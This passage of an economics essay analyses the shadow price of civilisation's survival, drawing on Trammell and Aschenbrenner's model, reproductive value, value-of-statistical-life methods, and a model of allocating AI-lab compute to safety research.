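A plan can satisfy conditions of this kind without being optimal, so a further argument must show that they are sufficient. Lecture notes from Helsinki GSE, a graduate school of economics, give two standard conditions that guarantee this. Mangasarian's condition requires the Hamiltonian to be jointly concave in the state and the control. Arrow's condition is weaker, requiring only that the Hamiltonian be concave in the state once it has been maximised over the control for each value of the state. Belyakov gives the same two conditions for infinite-horizon problems, citing Seierstad and Sydsæter's textbook.

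Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Lagrangian is not generally weakly concave in S and x, though they claim it is when they rely on Mangasarian's condition. Write the Hamiltonian as S·f(x), where f(x) = u − vδ is the net value of consuming the share x. Suppose f has its maximum of 1 at x = 0.9 and equals 0.9 at x = 0.7. The Hamiltonian is 1 when S is 1 and x is 0.9, and it is 0 when S is 0 and x is 0.5. Halfway between these points, S is 0.5 and x is 0.7, so the Hamiltonian is 0.45. A concave function would have to be at least 0.5 there, the average of 1 and 0.

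The matrix of second derivatives shows that the example is typical:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & f'(x)\\ f'(x) & S\,f''(x)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is −f′(x)², which is negative wherever f isn't flat, but joint concavity requires a determinant of at least zero. Joint concavity fails because the state is multiplied by a function of the control, and the product of two concave functions need not be concave.

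Arrow's condition does hold. The best x at a given date maximises f and doesn't depend on S, so the maximised Hamiltonian is linear in S and therefore weakly concave. Mangasarian's condition would also hold if z = Sx replaced x as the control, because the Hamiltonian would become S·f(z/S), which is jointly concave in S and z whenever f is concave. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is therefore right, although the reason they give for it doesn't work as it stands.

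It is also possible to prove sufficiency directly, in a few lines. Let v be the price along a plan that satisfies the conditions, and let m be the highest value of u − vδ that society can reach at each date. The equation for the price is then dv/dt = ρv − m. Take any rival plan, with consumption C′, hazard δ′ and survival probability S′. Differentiating as before gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-\rho t}S'_t v_t\right) = -e^{-\rho t}S'_t\,(m_t+\delta'_t v_t) \;\le\; -e^{-\rho t}S'_t\,u(C'_t).$$

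The inequality holds because m is at least as large as u(C′) − vδ′. Integrating from 0 to T, with S′ equal to 1 at the start, gives

$$\int_0^T e^{-\rho t}S'_t\,u(C'_t)\,dt \;\le\; v_0 - e^{-\rho T}S'_T v_T.$$

If the last term vanishes as T grows, no rival plan can deliver more than v₀, which is what the original plan delivers. The second part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's transversality condition guarantees that the last term vanishes. It requires the discounted price e^(−ρT)v to go to zero even if the survival probability does not fall. Since S′ can never exceed 1, the last term then vanishes for every rival, including a much safer plan whose survival probability stays high.

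The same inequality can be used to check whether the best plan is unique. Another plan can match v₀ only if it also maximises u − vδ at almost every date, so the best plan is unique if only one value of x does this at each date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a textbook theorem on uniqueness doesn't directly apply, because their Lagrangian is linear in S, and they suggest using S² as the state variable instead. They also give a second argument, which uses the fact that the starting price determines the whole path and doesn't need the change of variable.

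### Other multipliers for the same problem

The multiplier depends on the choice of state variable and on the date to which the planner discounts, even though the planner's problem and its solution stay the same. The table shows several versions of the multiplier for the constant case after a century, with a utility of 1, a discount rate of 0.02 and a hazard of 0.001. The survival probability by then is about 0.905.

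| State variable | Values discounted to | Multiplier | After a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival probability, S | date t | v | 47.6 |
| Survival probability, S | date 0 | e^(−ρt)v | 6.4 |
| Log of survival probability, log S | date t | Sv | 43.1 |
| Probability of catastrophe so far, 1 − S | date t | −v | −47.6 |
| Square of survival probability, S² | date t | v/(2S) | 26.3 |

The 6.4 is the price of 47.6 discounted back over a hundred years. Economists call the discounted price the present-value multiplier, and v the current-value multiplier. Without discounting, the two would be equal.

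The version with log S is easier to confuse with v, because the two are equal at date 0 and drift apart slowly. The log of survival falls at the rate δ, whatever its level, so its Hamiltonian is S·u − qδ, where q is the new multiplier. The costate equation becomes dq/dt = ρq − Su, with no hazard in it, and the solution is

$$q_t = \int_t^\infty e^{-\rho(s-t)}S_s\,u(C_s)\,ds = S_t v_t.$$

The price q is the value of the future before anyone knows whether civilisation will reach date t. In the gamble with an 80 percent chance of survival and a future worth 100, q is 80 and v is 100. Both are correct prices, but q is per unit of log survival and v is per unit of survival probability. A small increase in log survival raises the probability by the same proportion, which is a smaller absolute increase when the probability is lower.

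Any of these multipliers gives the right benefit if the analyst multiplies it by the change in the matching state variable. Suppose that after a century a safety measure removes the whole hazard of 0.001 for one year. This raises log S by 0.001, which is worth 0.001 times 43.1, or 0.043. It raises S by about 0.0009, and multiplying that by 47.6 also gives 0.043. Both results are the measure's value as seen from the start, when civilisation has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving to benefit from it. If civilisation has survived the century, the measure is worth 0.001 times 47.6, or 0.048.

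Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2022) give a more worrying example in *Shadow Prices and Optimal Cost in Economic Applications*. The manager of a fruit store decides how much pesticide to use against flies and how much fruit to keep for a second period. At the optimum, eliminating one more ton of flies costs $1.00 in pesticide. Khabarov et al. also estimate the cost of flies as a ratio of two shadow prices, the method that the climate model DICE uses for the social cost of carbon. Four mathematically equivalent ways of writing the problem give ratios of 0.767, 0.794, 1.000 and 1.027. They conclude that such ratios are arbitrary and of no use in applications.

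The example does not support so strong a conclusion. In the version that gives exactly 1.000, extra flies in the first period reduce the fruit carried over to the second. The other versions replace the number of flies with the pesticide rate in at least one equation. This substitution makes no difference at the optimum, but it omits part of the effect of adding a few hypothetical flies. The four figures therefore measure different things, one of which is what the manager would want to know.

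A careless substitution could make the shadow price of survival zero. Wrzaczek, Kuhn and colleagues (2009), in *The Reproductive Value in Distributed Optimal Control Models*, note that a modeller can either treat survival as a state variable, S, or write it into the objective as exponential decay, and that the two formulations are equivalent. But if a modeller keeps the equation for S and also replaces S in the objective with the exponential of minus the accumulated hazard, the multiplier on S is zero because S no longer affects the objective, even though the best policy is unchanged. The multiplier equals the value of civilisation only if an extra unit of S raises the weight on all later utility.

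### Reproductive value

Biologists had a formula of the same shape long before economists applied it to the end of the world. In 1930 Ronald Fisher defined the reproductive value of an individual of age a as

$$v(a)=\int_a^{\beta} e^{-r(s-a)}\,\frac{l(s)}{l(a)}\,m(s)\,ds.$$

Here l(s) is the probability of surviving from birth to age s, m(s) is the fertility rate at that age, and β is the oldest age of childbearing (unrelated to the β in the hazard function). The discount rate r is the population's long-run growth rate, known as Lotka's r. Replacing fertility with flow utility and extending the integral to infinity gives the price of civilisation's survival.

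Suppose an animal population has constant size, so that r is zero. Half of all newborns live to age one and then have one offspring each. Half of those survivors reach age two, when they have two offspring and die. A newborn's expected number of offspring is a half times one plus a quarter times two, which is one. An animal that has just reached age one, and has not yet bred, can expect one plus a half times two, so its reproductive value is two. The value doubles because the animal has survived a year that kills half of newborns, just as the shadow price of survival rises when civilisation gets through a dangerous period.

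Feichtinger, Kuhn and colleagues (2011), in *The reproductive value as part of the shadow price of population*, trace the link between reproductive value and shadow prices to Goodman (1982). Goodman modelled evolution as a decision-maker that chooses fertility at each age to maximise a cohort's total reproduction, within physiological limits. In this model, reproductive value at age a is the current shadow price of survival for an individual of that age. This is very close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's identity, with offspring in place of welfare.

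In Feichtinger and colleagues' models, a population can be valuable for reasons other than reproduction, and the price of an additional individual has two parts. The direct part is the individual's own contribution to the objective over the rest of its life. The indirect part is a generalised reproductive value, which weights expected births by the shadow price of a newborn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's price has only a direct part, because civilisation doesn't produce other civilisations in their model. They account for births within a civilisation, if at all, by adjusting the discount rate.

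The direct part can contain more than utility. Wrzaczek and colleagues describe a model of health spending in which an extra person consumes, earns income and pays for healthcare. The integrand is the person's utility plus their net contribution to the cohort's wealth multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's integral has no wealth term because the survival probability in their model affects only the weight on utility, not any budget.

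A shadow price can be negative, unlike Fisher's reproductive value. Feichtinger and colleagues give the example of a pest that destroys a valuable resource. An additional pest lowers the objective, and so do its expected descendants. The shadow price of civilisation's survival would likewise be negative if civilisation's expected discounted future utility were negative, and the derivation does not rule this out.

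The discount rates in the two formulas also have different sources. Fisher thought of a birth as the loan of a life, which the child repays through its own offspring. Lotka's r is the interest rate at which the expected repayments exactly cover the loan, so that a newborn's reproductive value is one. A demographer can therefore calculate r from birth and death rates, but no such calculation determines the planner's ρ.

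## Choosing between consumption and safety with the first-order condition

Once the planner knows v, the remaining decision is how much consumption to give up. A small sacrifice is worth making if v times the fall in the hazard rate is greater than the utility lost.

### The rule, and why past odds drop out

Suppose society lowers the consumed share x slightly for a short time. Consumption is Ax, so per unit of x the sacrifice costs A·u′(C) of utility a year, where u′ is marginal utility. It lowers the hazard by ∂δ/∂x, the slope of the hazard function. At the best x, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the loss and the gain from a small change are equal:

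$$S\,A\,u'(C) = S\,v\,\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial x}.$$

In the first-order condition on policy, S multiplies both the lost consumption and the benefit of safety, so it cancels. A dangerous past therefore doesn't change the best policy.

An analyst who drops S from only one side gets the wrong answer. For example, a planner might write a rule today for a date that civilisation has a 60 percent chance of reaching. If the planner multiplies the benefit of safety by 0.6 but counts the sacrifice in full, the rule will undervalue safety by 40 percent at that date, when the people following it will know that civilisation has survived.

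The cancellation requires the sacrifice and the fall in the hazard to happen at the same time. If society pays now for a shelter that reduces the hazard fifty years from now, we must discount the benefit and also multiply it by the probability that society survives those fifty years.

### The elasticity form

With the utility and hazard functions that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the condition becomes

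$$A^{1-\gamma}x^{-\gamma} = \beta\,\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta-1}\,v.$$

Multiplying both sides by x turns the left side into C^(1−γ) and the right side into a multiple of the hazard itself:

$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v.$$

This version is easier to use because it works in percentages. Cutting consumption by 1 percent lowers utility by about a hundredth of C^(1−γ) and lowers the hazard by about β percent. Since δv is the expected annual loss from catastrophe, the cut reduces that loss by about β percent.

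When utility is logarithmic, γ is 1 and the left side equals 1 however rich society is, so the planner accepts a hazard of 1/(βv). If β is 2 and v is 50, that hazard is 1 percent a year.

The same formula works for other hazard functions if β is replaced by the elasticity of the hazard with respect to x, which may vary with x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which each unit of consumption carries a small risk of catastrophe. Each unit has several safeguards that fail independently, and a catastrophe happens only if they all fail. The elasticity is then 1 + b/x, where b is larger when safeguards are more reliable. If each safeguard fails 37 percent of the time, b is 1, and the elasticity is 2 when society spends nothing on safety and 3 when it gives up half its potential consumption.

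### When the best amount of safety spending is zero

The condition assumes that the best x lies below 1. Society can't consume more than its whole potential, so the planner may want to raise x further and be unable to. This happens when, at x = 1, the left side of the condition is larger than the right:

$$A^{-(\alpha+\gamma-1)} > \bar\delta\,\beta\,v.$$

Economists call this a corner solution. The planner spends nothing on safety, although survival has a positive price and the hazard is above zero.

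If the first small sacrifice of consumption for safety isn't worth making, no larger one is. When β exceeds 1, each further cut in x adds less safety than the last, and it also reduces utility by more because people are already poorer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on β being above 1 for this step, but with their functions a weaker condition would be enough. As long as v is positive and β + γ exceeds 1, the net benefit of consuming more changes sign at most once as x rises, from positive to negative.

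Technology eventually moves the planner away from the corner. As A grows, the left side of the inequality falls exponentially in their model. The right side rises, because a more advanced society can have a better future at the same risk. The two sides are equal at a single date, t*, which is the switching date. From then on, the first-order condition holds with equality, and collecting the powers of x gives

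$$x_t = \left(\bar\delta\,\beta\,A_t^{\alpha+\gamma-1}\,v_t\right)^{-\frac{1}{\beta+\gamma-1}}, \qquad t > t^*.$$

At t* the formula gives x = 1, so safety spending starts from zero without a jump. The planner never chooses x = 0, because marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

The exponent limits how strongly policy responds to the shadow price. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the exponent is −0.4, so doubling v lowers x by 24 percent. The hazard is proportional to the square of x, so it falls by 43 percent.

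If the hazard depends on the speed of technological progress as well as the level of technology, the bracket gains an extra factor that rises with that speed. For any given v, the planner then gives up more consumption when progress is faster.

### The published calibration at year 75

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with these parameters:

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
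| Discount rate, ρ | 0.02 | central macroeconomic estimate |
| Curvature of utility, γ | 1.5 | central macroeconomic estimate |
| Growth of technology, g | 0.02 | central macroeconomic estimate |
| Initial technology, A₀ | 2 | makes a year of life at year 75 worth about four times annual consumption per person |
| Effect of technology on the hazard, α | 1 | chosen with β and δ̄ |
| Effect of the consumed share on the hazard, β | 2 | chosen with α and δ̄ |
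| Scale of the hazard, δ̄ | 0.00012 | gives a hazard of about 0.1 percent at year 75 |

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is 2024.

By year 75, technology has grown from 2 to 8.96. If society consumes everything, the hazard is 0.00012 times 8.96, or 0.00108 a year. The value of v depends on the whole future path, including the decades after the switch. Solving the model numerically gives a v of 69.8, about 52 times that year's flow utility of 1.33.

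Suppose society gives up 1 percent of its consumption for a year. The square root of 8.96 is 2.99, so C^(1−γ) is 0.334, and the sacrifice lowers utility by about 0.0033. It also lowers the hazard by about 2 percent, or 0.0000214. Multiplying that reduction by 69.8, the expected discounted value of the future, gives a gain of 0.0015. The loss is more than twice the gain, so the planner spends nothing on safety.

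The same calculation for other years shows how the two sides come together:

| Year | A | Hazard if x = 1 | v | Cost of giving up 1% | Gain from giving up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.024% | 50.0 | 0.0071 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 0.065% | 65.5 | 0.0043 | 0.0009 |
| 75 | 9.0 | 0.108% | 69.8 | 0.0033 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 0.177% | 72.7 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |

The cost and the gain are equal a few months after year 100. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, which reaches 27 percent by year 125.

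The price of survival, v, contributes surprisingly little to the switch. Between year 0 and year 100, the ratio of gain to cost rises by a factor of 29. The hazard accounts for a factor of 7.4, the falling utility value of consumption for 2.7, and the rise in v for only 1.45.

At year 75, v would have to be 155 to justify any spending on safety. In this calibration it can't exceed 100, because flow utility has a ceiling of 2 and a civilisation that enjoyed that level forever without any risk would be worth 2 divided by 0.02. Zero spending would therefore be optimal at year 75 even if the planner expected the best possible future. If the planner were more patient, with a discount rate of about 0.9 percent and everything else unchanged, v would reach 155 and spending would begin at year 75.

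### How productive safety has to be

An economist could dispute this conclusion without disputing the value of the future, because a β of about 4.3 would also bring the switch forward to year 75 at the original discount rate.

The hazard at x = 1 doesn't depend on β, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Two advisers can therefore agree on today's hazard, almost agree on the value of civilisation, and still disagree about whether to spend anything on safety, because they differ on how much risk the first sacrifice of consumption would remove. Knowing v alone is never enough to decide how much a society should spend, because v gives the value of reducing the hazard but not how much consumption must be given up to reduce it.

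Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose a β of 2 partly to make their chart easy to read, with the hazard starting to fall around year 100. The zero at year 75 is therefore not evidence that the world should have spent nothing on safety in 2024. In their appendix, they derive a β of at least about 87 from Shulman and Thornley's estimate of what well-targeted safety spending could achieve.

When β is near 87, multiplying it by the percentage cut in consumption overstates the reduction in the hazard. For a 1 percent cut, multiplying gives an 87 percent reduction, which would save 0.065. But each later part of the cut acts on a hazard that the earlier parts have already reduced, so the full cut multiplies the hazard by 0.99 to the power of 87, or about 0.42. This removes 58 percent of the hazard and saves about 0.044, still about thirteen times the value of the consumption given up.

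With v held at 69.8, the best sacrifice at year 75 would be about 3.4 percent of consumption, and it would remove about 95 percent of the hazard. A society with such productive safety measures would also face less danger later, which would raise v, but to no more than about 78. The best sacrifice would then rise only to about 3.5 percent.

At year 75, giving up 1 percent of consumption for a year wastes about 0.002 of utility if β is 2, while refusing to do so forgoes about 0.040 if β is 87. A planner choosing between no sacrifice and a 1 percent sacrifice would therefore make the sacrifice even if the higher figure had only a 5 percent chance of being right.

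### What the corner leaves out

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the corner solution has an unappealing consequence. In the simulation, the hazard rises only while society makes no sacrifice for safety, but over the past century the hazard and spending on safety have arguably risen together.

The corner exists because the first bit of safety spending has a limited effect on the hazard. They therefore try another hazard function:

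$$\delta_t = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}x_t^{\beta}\,\frac{1-(1-x_t)^{\varepsilon}}{x_t}, \qquad \tfrac12<\varepsilon<1.$$

Its graph is vertical at x = 1, so the first tiny sacrifice of consumption is extremely productive, and some spending on safety is worthwhile as long as v is positive. The planner's sacrifices grow smoothly, and the hazard keeps rising for a while before it falls.

With ε set to 0.6 and β still at 2, the optimal choice at year 75 under the first-order condition is to give up a little over 1 percent of potential consumption, which removes about 8 percent of the hazard. With the original function, it was optimal to give up nothing, at nearly the same hazard and the same price of survival. The functions differ mainly near x = 1, in how well the first safety measures work, so an estimate of the average effect of a large safety programme would reveal little about which is more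 accurate.

The infinite return on the first tiny sacrifice is not literally realistic. But cheap precautions probably exist before society starts any serious programme, so the smooth version seems better for judging whether to spend anything on safety. It has no such advantage for judging how much to spend, which still depends on ε and β.

### Accepting or refusing a risky technology

The first-order condition applies when society can adjust safety a little at a time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead considers a choice between two futures, one with transformative AI and one without. In one version of the model, AI makes consumption grow faster, and the extinction hazard rises with consumption. The planner's objective multiplies the utility of consumption by the probability of survival, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but there is no effort to reduce the risk in this AI-run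 world.

When the curvature of utility, γ, is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. This is partly because utility then has a ceiling, so extra growth soon adds little utility to offset the risk. When γ is 1 or less, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the tolerance rises with the growth rate.

Part of this caution comes from the lack of a middle option. A planner who could reduce the technology's risk at a modest cost might accept the technology, even with high curvature. The first-order condition would then determine how much to spend on reducing the risk.

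### Dividing computing power without a value of civilisation

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) applies similar marginal reasoning to an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and customer services. The risk of permanently losing human control over AI grows as the lab's models become more capable, while safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard from then on. The main scenario covers 18 months, in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts.

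A regulator chooses the division that minimises the total hazard over this period. Two limits apply. Customers may lose only a certain amount of service, and no step in capability may arrive more than 12 months late. If all three uses receive computing power and no other limit binds, the last unit must be worth the same in each:

$$W\times\text{extra capability} \;=\; R\times\text{extra safety knowledge} \;=\; \nu\times\text{extra services}.$$

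W is the shadow value of a gain in capability, R is the shadow value of safety knowledge, and ν is the price of services that comes from the limit on lost service. If the return to each use grows with the square root of the computing power it receives, each use's share is proportional to the square of its value coefficient, which combines the shadow value with the technology. If the coefficients are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1, capability research gets two-thirds of the computing power, and safety research and services get a sixth each.

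This looks like the rule for consumption and safety, but the objective is different. In Gan's model, the regulator discounts customer services at 3 percent a year but does not multiply them by the probability that civilisation has survived. Catastrophe enters only through the total hazard.

As a result, the shadow value of safety knowledge, R, is the hazard still to come. A unit of knowledge lowers all future hazard by the same proportion, so it is worth more when more danger lies ahead, but not when the future is longer or better. Gan notes that weighting services by survival would change this shadow value. Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's objective, each part of the later hazard would count in proportion to the value of civilisation at that date, discounted and weighted by the probability of surviving until then.

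The regulator still has to trade safety against services, but the limit on lost service now plays the role of v. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive over the 18 months. Gan finds that, at the best constant division under this limit, moving one more percentage point of computing power from customers to safety lowers an index of services by 0.39 and the total hazard by 0.033. A regulator who chooses this division therefore values a one-unit reduction in hazard at about 12 on the index, or roughly seven months of average service during the period. Raising total hazard from zero to one unit reduces the chance of survival from 100 percent to 37 percent.

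Gan chose the limit as a policy setting and didn't derive it from the value of the future, so the seven months of one company's services given up for that much safety isn't an estimate of what survival is worth. As an estimate, it would be absurdly low. The model can show how to get the most safety for a given loss of service, but v is needed to determine how much service society should be willing to lose.

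Gan's results also include corner solutions. If customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees when it finishes, delaying the finish loses a lot of service. Under the 11.5 percent limit, the best constant division then keeps capability research at its maximum of 50 percent and takes all the computing power for extra safety research from customers. Taking it from customers removes 0.084 of hazard per unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 if it comes from capability research. If customers can't use the freed computing power, slowing capability research removes more hazard per unit of service lost.

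Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs exposure to danger at each level of capability. At Gan's baseline productivity, the first effect is larger, so a unit of safety research removes 25 percent more hazard if its computing power comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. That advantage disappears when safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline.

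Gan's regulator spends most heavily on safety at the start, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner waits until society is rich. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, the ratio of safety research to customer services falls by at least 10 percent a month as long as neither is at a limit.

Three assumptions produce this result. The price ν is constant over time, so the marginal value of services doesn't fall as society gets richer. The danger ends after the 18 months, so the remaining hazard shrinks towards zero. Safety research depends on its share of computing power, while the value of a given share to customers grows as total computing power expands.

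In the scenario, a constant division that meets the service limit lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent, and shifting safety research towards the start lowers it to 51 percent. The starting figure of 75 percent is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Gan starts from 25 percent instead, early spending lowers the probability to about 14 percent, and the choice between taking computing power from customers and taking it from capability research stays the same.

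## Converting the price into consumption and money

The price of survival, v, is measured in utility, but governments set budgets in money. To convert v, we divide it by the marginal utility of consumption, u′(C), at the date when society pays. The result is the rate at which the planner would trade small amounts of consumption for small changes in survival probability.

### From utility to years of consumption

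At year 75 of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which stands for 2024, consumption is 8.96 and v is 69.8. Marginal utility is 8.96 to the power −1.5, or about 0.0373. Dividing v by marginal utility gives about 1,870 units of consumption, and dividing again by 8.96 turns this into years:

$$\frac{v}{u'(C)\,C} = \frac{69.8}{0.0373\times 8.96} \approx 209.$$

At the margin, a unit of survival probability is worth 209 years of current consumption, so an increase of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about 2 percent of one year's consumption.

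The 209 is the product of two numbers. The future is worth about 52 years of welfare at the year-75 level, and each of those years is worth about 4 years of consumption:

$$\frac{u(C)}{u'(C)\,C} = \frac{C^{\gamma-1}-1}{\gamma-1} \approx 4.0.$$

A year of life is worth more than everything a person consumes in it because marginal utility falls as consumption rises. People who pay for safety give up the least valuable part of their consumption to reduce the risk of losing all of it, including necessities such as food.

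Trammell and Aschenbrenner calibrated the model to this ratio. They take the target from *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same ratio to compare population growth with consumption growth. The estimate for the United States in 2019 was about 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that growth since then would raise the figure, but including poorer countries would lower it.

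Adhami and colleagues find an average ratio of nearly 3 across countries since 1960. A ratio of 3 would mean that people consume 6.25 times the level at which life is no better than non-existence, instead of about 9 times. With the hazard still at today's level, this would lower the price of survival by about a fifth, to roughly 165 years of consumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put world consumption at about $72.5 trillion a year. If civilisation's survival is worth 209 years of that consumption, a hundredth of a percentage point of survival probability is worth about $1.5 trillion.

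This figure treats the world as one average consumer. With γ at 1.5, a person who consumes four times as much as another loses only an eighth as much utility by giving up a dollar. The money price of survival is therefore higher when the rich pay, although its price in utility is the same. An estimate based on American incomes measures what Americans would pay, so we can't simply multiply it by the world's population.

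### The value of one person's life

Economists have long used the same method to value small changes in one person's risk of death. If people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, then a thousand of them will together pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life.

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, derived this value from a person's plan for a whole lifetime. For somebody who has reached age a, expected utility is

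$$EU_a=\int_a^\infty e^{-\rho(t-a)}\,\frac{S(t)}{S(a)}\,u(c_t,l_t)\,dt,$$

where S(t) is the probability of surviving from birth to age t, c is consumption and l is leisure. Apart from leisure, this is the integral for v, with one person's survival in place of civilisation's.

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), begin with a simpler case in which mortality is the same at every age and the person doesn't discount the future. Lifetime utility is then life expectancy times flow utility. Dividing by marginal utility gives the value of a life in units of output, and dividing again by life expectancy gives u/u′, the value of a year of life. Their utility function is the same as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's if its constant term is 1/(γ − 1).

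Rosen's own money value differs from this in one respect. He assumes that people put their savings into annuities, which pay survivors out of the wealth of those who die. If everybody becomes more likely to survive, the same savings have to support more people, so each of them consumes less. A year of life is then worth

$$\frac{u}{u'} - c + \text{earnings}.$$

If earnings just cover consumption, the last two terms cancel and u/u′ remains. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, civilisation has no savings and produces what it consumes for as long as it lasts, so the terms cancel and dividing v by marginal utility is correct. The same division would overstate the price for a civilisation that lived off a fixed stock of some resource, because each extra year of survival would leave less for the other years.

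Rosen's estimate comes from wages in dangerous jobs. Workers earned about $4 more a week in 1968 dollars, or $200 a year, for each additional 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death. This implies a value of $200,000 per statistical life, or $630,000 in 1986 dollars. The average worker was 42 and earned $20,800 a year.

Rosen found the value of one year by dividing the $630,000 by the worker's remaining life expectancy, discounted at an interest rate. At 8 percent, the discounted life expectancy is 10.8 years and a year is worth 2.8 times annual earnings. At 2 percent, it is 24.4 years and a year is worth 1.2 times annual earnings. Rosen also notes that estimates based on the risks of whole industries, instead of particular occupations, are up to five times larger. The 4 in the calibration is therefore a reasonable choice from a wide range, and that range makes the price of civilisation's survival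 in years of consumption uncertain too.

We can use what people pay for their own safety to infer the utility they expect from the rest of their lives. *When GDP Misleads* proposes measuring growth in lifetime utility this way, using growth in the value of a statistical life. However, no worker accepts lower wages in return for a safer civilisation, so behaviour in labour markets can help to set u, but a model has to supply the rest of v.

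### Discount rates for lives and for money

Money needs a higher discount rate than utility when society is getting richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner discounts utility at 2 percent a year. Consumption initially grows by 2 percent a year too, and with γ at 1.5 this lowers the utility of an extra unit of consumption by 3 percent a year. Ignoring the hazard, the planner therefore discounts future consumption at about 5 percent a year.

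A year of life is worth 36 units of consumption at year 75 and 84 at year 100. Discounted at 5 percent for 25 years, the 84 units are worth 24 at year 75. We get the same answer if we discount the utility of the year of life at 2 percent and then divide by marginal utility at year 75. Discounting the 84 units at 2 percent would give 51, more than twice the correct value.

Applying the money rate to lives causes the opposite error. In *The economics of human extinction*, a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh points out that at 5 percent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. He considers rates of 3 to 5 percent sensible for income or consumption but is much less comfortable applying them to the survival of future generations.

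The conversion supports this distinction. In the simulation, 3 of the discount rate's 5 percentage points arise because extra consumption is worth less to richer people, which is no reason to count their lives for less. At the remaining 2 percent, one life today counts for about 20,000 lives five hundred years from now. Many people would reject that ratio too, but it is far less extreme than the one implied by discounting lives at 5 percent.

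### When the change in risk is not small

Dividing by marginal utility gives the value of the first small sacrifice. As society gives up more, it gets poorer and each further unit it gives up lowers utility by more, so the marginal price overstates what society would pay for a large improvement.

At year 75, the hazard is 0.108 percent a year if society consumes everything. At the marginal price, removing that hazard for one year is worth 0.00108 times 209, or 22 percent of the year's consumption. But a society that gave up 22 percent would be worse off. To find the largest sacrifice it would accept, we set the utility lost equal to the value of the added survival probability:

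$$u(C)-u\big((1-f)C\big)=v\,\Delta S.$$

Here f is the share of the year's consumption given up and ΔS is the gain in survival probability. If z is the value of that gain at the marginal price, as a share of the year's consumption, then with γ at 1.5 the solution is

$$f = 1-\left(1+\frac{z}{2}\right)^{-2}.$$

When the marginal price z is 22.5 percent of the year's consumption, the largest acceptable sacrifice f is about 19 percent. For a full percentage point of survival probability, the marginal price is 209 percent, which society can't pay within the year, while the largest acceptable sacrifice is 76 percent.

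When society accepts an extra risk in return for more consumption, the marginal price instead understates the compensation it needs, because each further unit of consumption is worth less than the last. The table gives all three amounts as shares of consumption at year 75, assuming society pays or is compensated only in that year.

| Change in survival probability | Value at the marginal price | Largest sacrifice for a gain | Compensation for an equal loss |
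|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.108 points (one year's hazard) | 22% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.5 points | 104% | 57% | 338% |
| 1 point | 209% | 76% | no amount is enough |

The last entry follows from the ceiling on flow utility, which is 2. Flow utility at year 75 is already 1.33, so even unlimited consumption that year would add only 0.67, less than the 0.70 that a percentage point of survival probability is worth.

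Even without a ceiling, the marginal price would understate the compensation needed. It would be a serious mistake for a regulator to use the 209 percent figure to approve a technology with a one-percentage-point extinction risk and a large one-year gain.

Spreading the payment over several years narrows the gap between the marginal price and the largest acceptable sacrifice. If consumption stayed at its year-75 level and society paid for one percentage point over ten years, the marginal price would imply giving up about 23 percent of consumption a year, while the largest acceptable sacrifice would be about 20 percent. A person could also spread the payment by borrowing, but the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from.

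Willingness to pay for a safer world also differs from the amount society should spend. The 22 percent is the marginal value of removing the whole hazard for a year, and there may be no available measure that does this. When β is 2, optimal safety spending at year 75 is still zero.

### How applied studies price survival

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, and the benefit they count is the lower risk of death for people already alive.

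They start from Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Combining these gives about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so humanity could survive one. After allowing for survivors and for people who would die of other causes first, they put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe at about 1 percent over the decade.

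They estimate that well-targeted spending of $400 billion over the decade would lower the 1.85 percent risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would reduce an average American's risk of death by about 0.05 percentage points. At $10 million per statistical life, a conventional American figure, that reduction is worth about $5,200 a person. The programme's benefits would equal its cost if 77 million people, less than a quarter of the American population, each gained that much.

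Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive their high figure for β, the elasticity of the hazard, from the same estimate. With 2 percent growth and a 5 percent interest rate, world consumption over the next ten years has a present value of about $626 trillion. Spending $400 billion therefore multiplies consumption by about 0.99936. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points from 1.85 multiplies it by about 0.946. If the hazard is proportional to x raised to the power β, then

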